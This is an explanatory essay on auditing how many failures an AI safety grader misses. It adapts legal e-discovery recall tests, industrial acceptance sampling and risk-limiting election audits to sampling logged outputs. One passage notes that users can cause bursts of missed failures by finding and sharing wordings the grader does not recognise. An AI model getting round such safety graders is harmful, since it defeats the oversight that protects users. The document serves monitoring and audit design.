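O'Halloran and colleagues compared the methods on 169,000 of the more than 300 million documents collected in an Irish lawsuit over the accounts of a failed insurance company. They grouped the requests into ten topics, and ten barristers reviewed each topic with two ranking tools, one designed by Grossman and Cormack and the other by a leading commercial provider. An independent reviewer then read a sample from the different piles without knowing the barristers' decisions. The researchers also tested the commercial tool with the elusion test its provider recommends, and concluded that the test gave "inconsistent and improbably high recall estimates".

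ACEDS lists five of the estimate pairs. The table's last row comes from a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave LLP.

| Review | Recall by elusion sample | Recall by blind sample |
|---|---|---|
| O'Halloran and colleagues | 94% | 65% |
| | 91% | 55% |
| | 89% | 69% |
| | 67% | 42% |
| | 40% | 24% |
| Redgrave LLP | 100% | 64% |

ACEDS chose its five pairs of recall estimates to show large overestimates, so they are weak evidence of the average gap. But they do show that a standard discount would not correct the elusion estimate, because the blind estimate ranges from 60% to 78% of it, and the review with the highest recall by blind sample ranks third by elusion.

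The Redgrave study compared two ways of reviewing 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, a team of 24 reviewers using ranking software spent 1,123 hours on one review. In the other, a generative AI tool read the documents and one lawyer spent 18 hours. Deciding relevance took legal judgement, because a document counted as relevant only if it bore on whether someone had followed or broken US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances.

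The team's elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the software reported 100% recall. The sample didn't justify that figure, because finding no relevant documents in a sample only puts an upper bound on how many were missed. An expert then read a random 1,000 of all the documents without seeing earlier decisions, and marked 73 as relevant. The team had found about 47 of these, or 64%. Allowing for sampling error, its recall was probably between 53% and 74%. The AI tool had found 88% of the 73.

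The elusion sample came only from documents nobody had read, so it could not reveal relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly marked as not relevant. The software also learns from each wrong decision. Grossman and Cormack dispute the common belief that a few mislabelled documents can badly distort the rankings of good software. The problem is more serious if a whole team misreads the standard in the same way, because the software would then learn to rank a kind of relevant document low.

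### How far to trust the expert

The accuracy of a blind sample depends on the expert who reads it. After the first reading in the Redgrave study, the researchers showed their expert the AI tool's reasoning on documents he had marked not relevant. He changed ten to "relevant" and six to "borderline". If the ten were relevant, his first reading had missed 10 of 83 relevant documents, and the team's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had found. Cameron points out that the researchers did not do the same for documents he had marked relevant, so they could not learn whether the AI's reasoning would have changed his mind about some of those too. No second expert checked whether his changes were right.

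Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally competent teams review the same documents, each marks as relevant at most about 70% of what the other does. A good review will therefore often score about 70% when checked against an independent expert. The elusion test avoids this limit because it doesn't require anyone to confirm the reviewers' decisions.

Ordinary disagreement over hard documents may thus explain some of the gap between 100% and 64% in the Redgrave study. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the AI tool reached 88% against the same expert.

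### What courts have ordered

The best-known court order for a three-pile sample came from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case over the price of chicken. Magistrate Judge Gilbert (2018) adopted a protocol signed by Maura Grossman, the court-appointed special master (an outside expert who helps manage a case).

1. Draw 500 documents at random from those marked relevant, 500 from those marked not relevant, and 2,000 from those nobody read.
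2. Mix the 3,000 together and give them to a lawyer who knows the case, with no sign of which pile each came from.
3. Scale each result up to its pile and compute recall, as in the ACEDS example.
4. Give the other side the results, along with any relevant documents in the sample that it has not already received, unless they are legally privileged.

The protocol also applies when people read every document without ranking software. In that case, the sample is 500 documents from the first pile and 2,500 from the second.

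The order describes a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but does not treat that range as sufficient on its own. The parties must also look at which documents the sample found, since a few new and important ones can matter more than many near-duplicates. The range makes sense only for a blind check by an expert. In the ACEDS example, the elusion figure of 76% falls inside the range, but the figure that can be compared with it is 37%.

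The protocol starts after any keyword search has excluded documents, and it assumes that the remaining collection is adequate. Grossman and Cormack recommend a fourth sample, drawn from the excluded documents. The losses at each stage compound, as they do in a pipeline of graders.

In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a 2023 patent case, special master Favro had to decide whether a low elusion rate was enough to end a search. Deal Genius had sampled 2,397 of the documents its search had left out and found 2 relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. O2COOL then proposed a new search term that matched 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro estimated from the sample that about 530 relevant documents remained among 662,502. Finding two in a sample of that size is consistent with a total anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

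Favro took the 28 documents as a sign that the elusion test might be unreliable. But the sample covered only 0.4% of the pile, so it had an 89% chance of containing none of them, and finding 28 more is unsurprising if about 530 remain. He had a better reason in that Deal Genius had collected two people's entire mailboxes, far beyond the period in dispute. The extra emails lowered the elusion rate without reducing the number of missed documents. He ordered the company to review another 50 documents that a second new search term had matched.

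Favro gives 2% as an example of a rate that parties might agree to accept, which would allow more than 13,000 missed documents in this pile. Deal Genius had just handed over 54 documents from the searches in question. If those searches had found only these 54, then 530 missed documents would mean a recall of about 9%. If we count the two thousand or more documents that Deal Genius had produced late under all its searches, recall would be about 80%.

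Two later courts refused to accept an elusion sample alone. In 2024 the judge handling passengers' sexual assault claims against Uber required samples from all three piles, in the same sizes as Gilbert's, according to ACEDS. The judge also required Uber to disclose its recall but set no minimum. In April 2025, in litigation over insulin prices, Magistrate Judge Singh ordered the defendant to follow the *Broiler Chicken* method. She was reluctant to let one side dictate the other's checks, but she found that the defendant's proposal risked "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations".

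### The case for the simpler test

*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law journal article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, sets out the position of the party that has to search its files. Federal rules require a reasonable search in proportion to what is at stake, and no review finds everything. Courts generally accept that a party knows its own files best and should choose its own methods. Document review is also the largest discovery cost, about 73% of the total by one survey. In one case, handling about 322,500 documents cost almost $792,000.

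They still list elusion testing as an option for software that learns continuously, because the main worry there is the low-scoring documents that nobody read. But for the final check on a whole review, they recommend a single random sample of all the documents, read blind, which puts them close to the critics' position.

Cost is a weaker objection in large cases than in small ones. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol takes 1,000 more reviews than its elusion sample alone, or three to four working days at 300 documents a day. The reviewers in the ACEDS example had already read a million documents, which is over 3,000 days' work. The larger risk for a party is a bad result, since a recall of 37% could force it to read 750,000 documents again. But in a dispute over a few thousand documents, 3,000 extra reviews could cost as much as the original search, and Gilbert's order lets a party object to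 the sample size on that ground.

Lewis and colleagues note that courts have sanctioned parties that missed recall targets they had committed to. Ahmadia and colleagues accordingly advise against promising a specific recall figure before the review starts.

People on both sides have a stake in the outcome. Three of the law journal article's five authors work for Relativity, whose ranking software Redgrave tested. The ACEDS article's author has advised plaintiffs in the Uber and insulin cases. Grossman helped write the *Broiler Chicken* protocol and the 2024 study, which found that a tool she had co-designed beat its commercial rival. The Redgrave result deserves extra weight because the study set out to compare two Relativity products, and its finding that the elusion test failed was incidental.

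A single random sample works well when a quarter of the documents are relevant, as in Ahmadia and colleagues' main example, where reviewing 1,600 documents turns up about 400 relevant ones. For rare failures in AI outputs, sampling each pile separately is better, for the same reason that it improves on Tenenbein's single subsample.

### When people have already cleared some flagged outputs

AI companies often have staff read the outputs a grader flags and dismiss those they judge to be false alarms. These dismissed outputs correspond to the documents that reviewers marked not relevant, and an audit that samples only unflagged outputs will not check them.

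Suppose the grader in the running example flags 5,000 outputs instead of 1,000. Staff confirm 800 as failures and clear the other 4,200. An auditor reviews 15,000 of the 995,000 unflagged outputs, finds no failures, and concludes that the grader missed at most about 200, a miss rate of at most 20%. If one in ten of the cleared outputs was really a failure, staff wrongly cleared 420 failures, and the grader and staff together missed at least 34% of all failures.

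Reviewing a random 400 of the cleared outputs would reveal the problem, because about 40 of them should be failures. This would add less than 3% to the number of reviews and estimate the number of dismissed failures with a standard error of about 60. Mixing the cleared outputs into the unflagged pile and drawing 15,400 from the combined pile would work less well, because the sample would contain only six or seven of the dismissed failures and the standard error would be about 165. With the separate sample of cleared outputs, the upper bound on the miss rate of the whole process would be about 50%, well above the 20% that the first sample suggested.

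The auditor must also decide whether to judge the grader or the whole process. The grader flagged all 420 dismissed failures, so they count as caught when judging the grader alone. By that count, it flagged about 1,220 failures and missed at most about 14%. A company that saw only the 50% figure might spend months improving the grader when its staff needed clearer instructions or more time per output.

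The auditor should also take a small sample of the confirmed failures. If staff wrongly confirmed 80 of the 800, the process caught only 720 failures, and its miss rate is higher than it looks. The expert should read all three samples in one mixed batch and should not have made any of the original decisions. If the company uses staff decisions to retrain the grader or adjust its threshold, the auditor should sample the cleared outputs first, so that staff mistakes do not carry over into the next version.

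Once the audit has found a few missed failures, searching for similar outputs may find more of them far faster than further random sampling. In *Deal Genius*, all 28 documents that matched the new search term were relevant, compared with 2 of the 2,397 in the random sample. Failures found this way add to the count of known failures, but the auditor must keep them out of the random sample's estimate because their chance of selection is unknown.

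## Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

An audit often has to end in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a company should publish a month's failure count or keep a grader in service, and an estimate with a wide interval may not settle it. Factories face the same kind of decision about goods they can't inspect one by one, and they use a method called acceptance sampling. An inspector draws a random sample of n items from a batch, called a lot, and accepts the lot if at most c of them are defective. The sample size n and the acceptance number c, both chosen in advance, make up the sampling plan. In a grader audit, the lot is the month's unflagged outputs and the defective items are missed failures.

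Engineers in the American telephone industry developed the method in the 1920s. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) aimed to protect the buyer from bad lots with as little inspection as possible. The US Army and Navy wrote their own plans during the Second World War, and the military merged them into a single standard in 1950. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted a version in 1974, and its descendants, the ISO 2859 series, are still in use. Part 1 covers a continuing series of lots from one producer, and part 2 covers isolated lots.

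ISO published the third edition of ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, in January 2026. Vandenbemden wrote that April, in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026), that ISO's editors had introduced several errors, so anyone using the standard's tables should look for a corrected version.

### Two plans and their curves

A sampling plan can err by accepting a bad lot or rejecting a good one. The buyer sets a limiting quality, which is a defect rate that the plan should rarely accept. The chance of accepting a lot with that defect rate is the consumer's risk. The acceptance quality limit is the highest average defect rate that counts as satisfactory, and the chance of rejecting a lot at that rate is the producer's risk. In an audit, the producer is the team that runs the grader, and the consumer is anyone who relies on the grader's failure count.

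An operating characteristic curve plots the chance of accepting a batch against its true defect rate. The next table extends the earlier comparison of two plans for the running example, one allowing no failures in 15,000 reviews and the other allowing three in 38,700.

| True miss rate | Missed failures | n = 15,000, c = 0 | n = 38,700, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 89% | over 99% |
| 5% | 42 | 53% | 92% |
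| 10% | 89 | 26% | 55% |
| 15% | 141 | 12% | 21% |
| 20% | 200 | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 343 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

If the limiting quality is a 20% miss rate, both plans have a consumer's risk of 5%. If a 5% miss rate is satisfactory, the producer's risk is 47% under the first plan and 8% under the second. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards agency NIST, explains how to find n and c by solving two equations. Setting both risks at 5% here requires about 45,700 reviews with four failures allowed.

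The chance that an accepted lot is bad can differ from the plan's consumer's risk, because it also depends on how common bad lots are. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) note that the standards' risks are useful for designing a plan but can't be used to judge a lot after inspection, because they start from a defect rate that nobody knows. Suppose the grader misses 20% of failures in bad months and 5% in good ones, and half of all months are bad. After a pass, the chance that the month was bad is about 9% under the first plan and 5% under the second. If nine months in ten are bad, those chances rise to 46% and 33%. Göb and colleagues recommend estimating how common bad lots are from past inspections or, failing that, from expert judgment.

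### A second sample only when the first is unclear

A double sampling plan saves work by stopping early when the first sample gives a clear result. Under the US Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991), the inspector first checks 52 items from a lot of more than 100,000. The lot passes if none is defective and fails if seven or more are. If one to six are defective, the inspector checks another 52 and accepts the lot if at most six of the 104 are defective.

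An auditor could replace the 38,700-review plan with one that starts with a sample of 20,200 outputs. The grader would pass if experts found no failures in the sample and fail if they found four or more. If they found one, two or three, they would read another 20,200 outputs and pass the grader if the two samples together contained no more than three failures. A grader with a 20% miss rate would again pass 5% of the time, and one with a 5% miss rate would pass 91% of the time. Auditing the grader with the 5% miss rate would take about 31,600 reviews on average, 18% fewer than the original plan. A grader that missed half of all failures would almost always fail after the first sample.

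In the earlier example, extending a sample after a disappointing result raised the consumer's risk, but here the 5% risk already accounts for the second sample. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, found that double sampling usually saved more than 10% of inspection and sometimes as much as 50%. They also warned that interrupting work to draw a second sample can cost more than it saves. An audit team has a similar problem if it must keep experts available for a second round that may never happen.

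### Dimm's five-stage test

Multiple sampling extends the idea to more than two stages. Dimm's proposed test for legal discovery has five. Reviewers read random documents from the whole collection until they have found 25 relevant ones, then count how many of them the search had retrieved. If the count is neither high nor low enough to decide, they continue to 50 relevant documents, then if necessary to 100, 200 and 400. These boundaries are for a test centred on 75% recall.

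| Relevant documents found so far | Search fails if it retrieved at most | Search passes if it retrieved at least |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 | 24 |
| 50 | 32 | 43 |
| 100 | 69 | 82 |
| 200 | 145 | 156 |
| 400 | 300 | 301 |

To pass at once, a search must have found 96% of the first 25 relevant documents, but only just over 75% of 400. Small samples vary more, so Dimm set the early boundaries far apart to keep a lucky or unlucky start from often deciding the outcome. Over all five stages, a search with recall below 70% passes at most 2.5% of the time, and one with recall above 80% fails at most 2.5% of the time. A search with exactly 75% recall passes about half the time, so a party that considers 75% adequate should centre the test on 70%.

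Reviewers have less work the further the true recall is from the centre. They need to find 272 relevant documents on average if recall is 75%, 183 if it is 80%, 50 if it is 90% and 34 if it is 95%. A very poor search also fails quickly, after about 31 if recall is 50%. Dimm hoped that the shorter test at high recall would encourage parties to search more thoroughly, since it would recover some of the cost.

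Dimm's tables include a version that suits an audit tolerating a 20% miss rate. It is centred on 85% recall, accepts a 5% risk of error on either side, and has stages at 24, 45, 83, 153 and 280 failures. A grader with a 10% miss rate passes at least 95% of the time, while the plan that allows three failures in 38,700 passes it 55% of the time. In the running example, the test would take about 99,000 reviews on average for that grader and 55,000 for one with a 5% miss rate. An unlucky audit that reached the last stage would take more than 300,000. To separate good graders from bad ones equally well, a single sample of unflagged outputs would need about 120,000 reviews, with 16 failures allowed.

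Stopping early makes the sample's estimate of recall biased. A search that passes at the first stage has retrieved at least 24 of 25 documents, partly by luck, so the auditor shouldn't report 96% as its recall. Election auditors take early stopping further, using rules that allow a decision after every review.

### Re-grading the batches that fail

Dodge and Romig's tables assume rectifying inspection, in which inspectors check every item in a rejected lot and replace the defective ones. This changes which plan requires the least inspection. Their example is a lot of 1,000 pieces with a limiting quality of 3%, from a factory whose usual defect rate is 0.45%. If inspectors sample 75 pieces and allow no defects in the sample, they reject 29% of such lots and check 340 pieces per lot on average. If they sample 170 and allow two defects, the average falls to 205.

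The same happens in the running example if a failed month means re-grading all the remaining unflagged outputs with a better method. With a 5% miss rate, the plan that allows no failures would require reviewing or re-grading about 476,000 outputs per month on average, and the plan that allows three would require about 119,000.

Rectifying inspection also limits the average number of defects that get through in the long run, whatever the quality of the incoming lots. The most defects get through when quality is intermediate, because good lots contain few defects and nearly every bad lot fails, so inspectors remove its defects. In an example from NIST, where inspectors check 52 items from each lot of 10,000 and allow three defects, the average outgoing defect rate peaks at 3.7% when 6% of incoming items are defective and falls to 1.4% when 12% are.

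For a plan with c = 0, a lot with defect rate e passes with probability (1 − e)^n, or about exp(−n × e). A lot that fails ends up with no defects, so the average outgoing defect rate is about e × exp(−n × e). This rate peaks at e = 1/n, where it is about 1/(2.718 × n), or 0.37/n.

With 15,000 reviews, the average number of missed failures left uncounted is highest when the grader misses about 67 a month. That grader passes 37% of the time, so an average of 24 or 25 missed failures a month remain uncounted. The plan with 38,700 reviews and three failures allowed leaves an average of about 50 in its worst case, because it sends fewer months back for re-grading. These are averages, so if the grader misses 67 failures every month, each month that passes still contains all 67, and which months are re-graded is random.

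Dodge and Romig's limit depends on their assumption that inspectors never overlook a defect. Experts can't read 984,000 outputs, so another model would have to do the re-grading. Suppose that model catches only 35% of the failures the grader missed, as in the earlier example of two models with correlated errors. If the grader missed 800 failures, the month would almost certainly fail the test, and re-grading would find 280 and leave 520. If the grader missed 8,000, re-grading would leave 5,200. The number left keeps growing with the number missed, so there is no longer a worst case.

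### Where AI outputs differ from factory lots

A factory lot consists of items made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. For AI outputs, each product needs its own lot, and a new lot starts after every update to the model or the grader, which can happen several times a month.

Testing smaller lots separately takes more reviews in total. If the auditor in the running example divides the month into four equal weeks, each has about 250,000 unflagged outputs and 200 caught failures. Showing that one week's miss rate is at most 20% takes about 14,500 reviews with no failures found, almost as many as for the whole month, so testing all four weeks takes about 58,000.

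The standards handle changes in quality from batch to batch by switching between stricter and looser plans. Under the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the ancestor of ISO's current part 1, inspectors move to a tightened plan when two of five or fewer consecutive lots fail. They return to the normal plan after five consecutive lots pass. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, sampling stops until the producer has fixed the cause.

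These rules work badly with a plan that often rejects good graders. A grader with a steady 5% miss rate has a 77% chance of failing the test at least twice in its first five months under the plan with c = 0, but only a 6% chance with c = 3. A team that keeps seeing a good grader fail may start to ignore the test.

If the auditor draws outputs individually and at random, the chance of passing depends only on how many missed failures the month contains, even if they all come from one user. But when missed failures cluster in certain months, past months are a poor guide to the next one. Suppose the grader misses 420 failures in one month out of ten and none in the others. It misses 42 a month on average, like the grader with a 5% miss rate, but under either plan it would pass in the nine months without misses and almost certainly fail in the other.

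People who want harmful outputs can cause a burst of missed failures by finding a wording that the grader doesn't recognise and sharing it. The rules for relaxing inspection are therefore risky for a safety grader. ISO's new edition lets inspectors skip randomly chosen lots once a producer has a good record, but a chatbot's record may be good only because nobody has yet found a way around its grader.

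The 1989 standard requires the producer to store each lot intact during inspection, so that a bad one never reaches the buyer. By the time an auditor rejects a month of AI outputs, users have usually read them. Rejection can still lead to a corrected published count, a search for the missed failures and a better grader, but it can't prevent the harm. To prevent it, a company could audit a limited release before giving the system to everyone.

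Dodge and Romig caution that sampling may be unsuitable for a vital feature when checking every item is feasible. Allowing three failures may be reasonable for botched orders, but few companies would want to accept a month's outputs after reviewers found three sets of usable instructions for a weapon. The 1989 standard lets the user set separate limits for different classes of defect, so an auditor could allow no failures in the most serious class and a few in the others. Under the standard, a tolerated rate gives the producer no right to supply any defective item. Similarly, a company still has to deal with every failure found in the sample.

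Published sampling tables may not go low enough for this kind of audit. The lowest acceptance quality limit in the 1989 standard is 0.01%, which the standard describes as unsuitable where defects run to a few parts per million. In the running example, 0.01% of the unflagged outputs is about 100 missed failures, a miss rate of 11%. A 5% miss rate would mean that only 0.004% of the unflagged outputs are failures. The lowest limiting quality in Dodge and Romig's tables is 0.5%, so an auditor who used the 0.5% table could accept a grader that missed about 5,000 failures and caught 800.

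Published plans also commonly set the consumer's risk at 10%. According to Bernburg and Klauenberg's *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive* (2025), ISO's plans for isolated lots limit it to about that level, with a producer's risk of 5%. At 10%, the audit with no failures allowed would need about 11,500 reviews instead of 15,000. Because the tables don't cover such low failure rates, an auditor has to calculate a plan from the binomial or hypergeometric distribution. ISO's 2026 edition replaces its printed operating characteristic curves with instructions for constructing them.

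## Stopping early: the model of risk-limiting election audits

Acceptance sampling plans fix in advance when an inspector may stop, but election auditors in several US states can stop after any ballot and still limit the chance of confirming a wrong result. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand to check whether the machine count gave the right winner. They continue until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot.

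The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full hand count when the reported winner lost. With a limit of 10%, an audit has at least a 90% chance of correcting a wrong result. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, warn against reading the risk limit as the chance that the final result is wrong. If the machines almost never name the wrong winner, that chance is far below 10%. The audit can't spoil a correct result, because officials change the winner only after a full hand count. It tests only whether the reported winner won, so the vote totals may still contain errors.

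### How the evidence builds up ballot by ballot

Suppose the machines report that Alice beat Bob with 60% of the votes. The auditors test the claim that Alice did not win. Among the results in which she didn't win, a tie is the hardest to tell apart from a real win, so evidence strong enough to rule out a tie also rules out the others.

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random and read it.
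3. If it is a vote for Alice, multiply the score by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If it is a vote for Bob, multiply it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Each factor is the probability of drawing such a ballot if the reported share is right, divided by its probability in a tie.
4. If the score has reached one divided by the risk limit, which is 10 for a 10% limit, stop and confirm the result. Otherwise go back to step 2.

If the first 13 ballots are all for Alice, the score is 1.2^13, or about 10.7, and the audit stops. Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012) proposed this rule in *BRAVO*. They calculated the expected number of ballots for 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, and the median was 307. Close races require many more ballots. A similar rule in Lindeman and Stark's introduction needs 120 ballots on average if the winner has 60% of the vote, 480 at 55% and 3,860 at 52%. The number of votes cast hardly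 matters. Barack Obama won California in 2008 with 61.1% of the vote, and roughly 97 of the 13.7 million ballots would have been enough to confirm it.

Checking after every ballot would invalidate an ordinary statistical test, because each check is another opportunity for chance to mislead the auditors. The score avoids this problem because, in a tie, it behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Each ballot is as likely to raise the score by 20% as to lower it by 20%, so the score stays at 1 on average. Suppose a gambler starts with $1, never goes into debt, and stops on reaching $10. If the chance of reaching $10 were more than 10%, the gambler would end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. In a tie, the chance of the score ever reaching 10 is therefore at most 10%, however long the auditors continue and however often they check. This result is called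 Ville's inequality.

The statistician Abraham Wald published the underlying test in 1945. His version also has a lower limit, at which the tester stops and accepts the opposite claim. Vora (2019) explains in *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections* that BRAVO is Wald's test with the allowed chance of an unnecessary hand count set to zero, so it has no lower limit. Lindeman and Stark's introductory rule keeps the lower limit and allows a 1% chance of an unnecessary count.

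Officials usually pull ballots in rounds, and recording the order of the ballots can let them stop sooner. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which auditors draw 20 ballots at a time. The score passes the threshold at the 22nd ballot but is below it again at ballots 40 and 60. Auditors who recorded the order can stop after 40 ballots, while those who check only the totals at the end of each round need 80. The paper's own rule needs about half as many ballots as checking BRAVO at the end of each round, but the proof that it limits the risk requires auditors to fix the round sizes beforehand.

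Experts reviewing AI outputs also work in batches. Their verdicts on difficult cases arrive later than those on clear ones, so a score based only on the verdicts received so far would be too favourable to the grader. The auditor should update the score in the order in which the outputs were drawn and wait for any missing verdict.

### Betting and confidence sequences

The factors 1.2 and 0.8 amount to a bet that Alice's share is 60%. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) lets auditors choose the size of the bet before each ballot, based on the ballots drawn so far. A bad bet makes the audit longer without raising the risk, because no betting strategy makes money on average in a fair game. When the reported totals are reliable, auditors can calculate a good bet from them. Otherwise they can split the starting stake among several bets of different sizes and add up the results.

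Auditors can use the same idea to estimate Alice's share. They run a separate bet against each possible value and discard a value once the bet against it has multiplied its stake by 20. The remaining values form a confidence sequence, a range that the auditors recalculate after every ballot. There is at least a 95% chance that the range contains the true share at every point in the audit. An ordinary 95% interval has this coverage only for a single sample size chosen in advance.

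Waudby-Smith and colleagues demonstrated the method on results from Canada's 2019 election. In the Waterloo district, where the Liberals won 31,085 of 63,708 votes, about 160 ballots were enough to confirm that the Liberals had beaten each of the other parties. *RiLACS* also shows that auditors don't need a stricter risk limit for each comparison, because they confirm the result only if every comparison succeeds. Likewise, a company that claims a miss rate below 20% in each of five languages can test each language at 5% if it confirms the claim only when all five pass.

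*Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) builds on the betting process for each seat to test claims about many seats together.

### Use in US elections

No state required risk-limiting audits when Lindeman and Stark published their introduction in 2012. In August 2026, seven states did and 36 required traditional audits, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*. MAP's *Risk Limiting Audits Required* (2026) lists the seven as Colorado, Georgia, Maryland, Nevada, Rhode Island, Texas and Virginia. Another nine states allow them, pilot them or otherwise conduct them. Connecticut, one of the nine, will require them from 2027.

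Texas began its first mandatory statewide audit in November 2026. Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public to select the ballots (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). The audited races included the US Senate race, which James Talarico won by 12 percentage points. A small sample is enough to check who won such a one-sided race, as the California example shows, but critics objected that the audit covers only a fraction of the votes. They also wanted checks on voter eligibility, which a sample of ballots cannot provide.

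Some audits are much larger, such as Georgia's in November, which covered 20 contests and involved counting more than a million ballots by hand, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). An audit grows quickly if officials count whole batches of ballots rather than individual ones. Lindeman and Stark note that a random sample of 100 single ballots can be almost as informative as a random sample of 100 entire precincts.

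### Testing a claim about the miss rate

Suppose a company claims that the grader in the running example misses less than 20% of failures. The grader caught 800, so the claim is false if it missed 200 or more among the 999,000 unflagged outputs. The false case that is hardest to detect is exactly 200 missed failures, which corresponds to a tie in an election audit. The auditor also needs a miss rate to bet on and chooses 5%, or about 42 missed failures.

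Each harmless output multiplies the score by

(1 − 42/999,000) / (1 − 200/999,000) ≈ 1.000158,

and each missed failure multiplies it by 42/200, or about 0.21. With a risk limit of 5%, the auditor confirms the claim when the score reaches 20. If the experts find no failures, that takes about 19,000 reviews. Each missed failure they find adds about 9,900 more, because the score needs that many harmless outputs to recover.

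| Missed failures found | Reviews needed | Chance that a grader with a 5% miss rate has passed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19,000 | 45% |
| 1 | 28,800 | 69% |
| 2 | 38,700 | 81% |
| 3 | 48,500 | 89% |
| 4 | 58,400 | 93% |

A grader with a 5% miss rate passes the sequential audit after about 32,000 reviews on average. The fixed sample of 15,000 with no failures allowed takes fewer reviews, but this grader fails it almost half the time, while in the sequential audit finding a missed failure only delays the result. Being able to continue means the sequential audit takes longer even when the auditor finds no failures. After 15,000 reviews with no failures, the score is only about 10.7, and the auditor has to read another 4,000 outputs. A grader that misses exactly 20% of failures passes at most 5% of the time under either method.

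The two-sample plan described earlier takes about as many reviews on average as the sequential audit and has a fixed maximum. The sequential audit therefore saves little over a well-designed staged plan. Its advantage is that the auditor doesn't have to know the budget beforehand and can continue if more money or reviewers become available.

The rate the auditor bets on affects the audit's length. The averages in the next table leave out the small effect of the pile shrinking as experts read it.

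| Rate the auditor bets on | Clean reviews needed | Added by each missed failure | Average if the true miss rate is 5% | Average if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,600 | 16,700 | 53,000 | more than half of audits never stop early |
| 5% | 19,000 | 9,900 | 32,000 | 154,000 |
| 10% | 26,900 | 7,300 | 39,000 | 77,000 |

Under the 5% bet, the score tends to shrink if the grader misses more than about 11% of failures, even when the claim that it misses less than 20% is true. An auditor who is unsure how good the grader is can put half the starting stake on 5% and half on 10%, as in *RiLACS*. A clean run then takes about 21,400 reviews.

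The auditor can catch bad graders quickly by also stopping and rejecting the claim when the score under the 5% bet falls to one twentieth. By the same reasoning with the two rates swapped, a grader with a 5% miss rate would be rejected at most 5% of the time. A grader that misses half of all failures would be rejected after about 3,600 reviews on average.

### Where the comparison with elections fails

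| Election audit | Audit of a grader |
|---|---|
| Paper ballots | Logged outputs and their reference reviews |
| Manifest listing every batch of ballots | Sampling frame |
| Reported outcome: "Alice won" | Safety claim: "the miss rate is below 20%" |
| A tie | A miss rate of exactly 20% |
| A ballot that the machine misread in the winner's favour | A failure that the grader missed |
| Risk limit | Largest chance of confirming a false claim |
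| Full hand count | Reference review of every unflagged output |

The closest parallel to a grader audit is a comparison audit, in which officials check the machine's reading of each sampled ballot against the paper. With a 10% risk limit and no errors found, Lindeman and Stark's rule requires 4.8/m ballots, where m is the winner's margin in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. A margin of 12%, as in the Texas Senate race, would take about 40 ballots, and a margin of 5% would take 96. Each vote in the sample that the machine switched from the loser to the winner adds 7/m ballots.

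In the running example, 200 missed failures, or only 0.02% of the unflagged outputs, are enough to make the claim false. The same rule would require 24,000 ballots for an election with a 0.02% margin. Arizona orders a full recount when the margin is 0.5% or less, according to MIT Election Lab, so a race that close would go straight to a recount there.

**A full count would take too long.** Reading all 999,000 unflagged outputs at one minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work, so an audit of a grader needs a maximum number of reviews. This limit doesn't raise the chance of confirming a false claim, but it means the audit can no longer correct one. If the audit reaches the limit without confirming the claim, it ends without a conclusion, and the number of missed failures remains unknown.

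Good graders will often go unconfirmed too. With a maximum of 38,700 reviews and the 5% bet, a grader with a 5% miss rate goes unconfirmed 19% of the time, and a grader with a 10% miss rate goes unconfirmed 59% of the time. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) had the same problem in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, which tested whether automated decisions treated two groups of people similarly. Their audits often used up their queries without reaching a conclusion when the true gap between the groups was close to the tolerated one.

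The auditor should set a maximum number of reviews before starting and report the bound from the confidence sequence if the audit reaches it. Suppose the experts have found three missed failures in 38,700 reviews. The confidence sequence for the 5% bet gives an upper bound of about 261 missed failures, or a miss rate of 25%. A sample size fixed at 38,700 from the start would have given a bound of about 200, or 20%. Switching to this smaller bound after seeing the results would break the 95% guarantee.

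Risk-limiting audits assume that each ballot has a correct reading, and officials settle the rules for unclear marks beforehand. Experts disagree more often about AI outputs, and each harmless output they wrongly mark as a failure cancels the gain from 9,900 clean reviews. The score tends to shrink if they mark more than about one output in 10,000, rightly or wrongly, so wrongly marking 0.1% of harmless outputs could keep even a perfect grader from passing. The second review of hits therefore has to finish before the auditor updates the score. If reviewers overlook 30% of real failures, a clean run needs about 27,000 reviews instead of 19,000.

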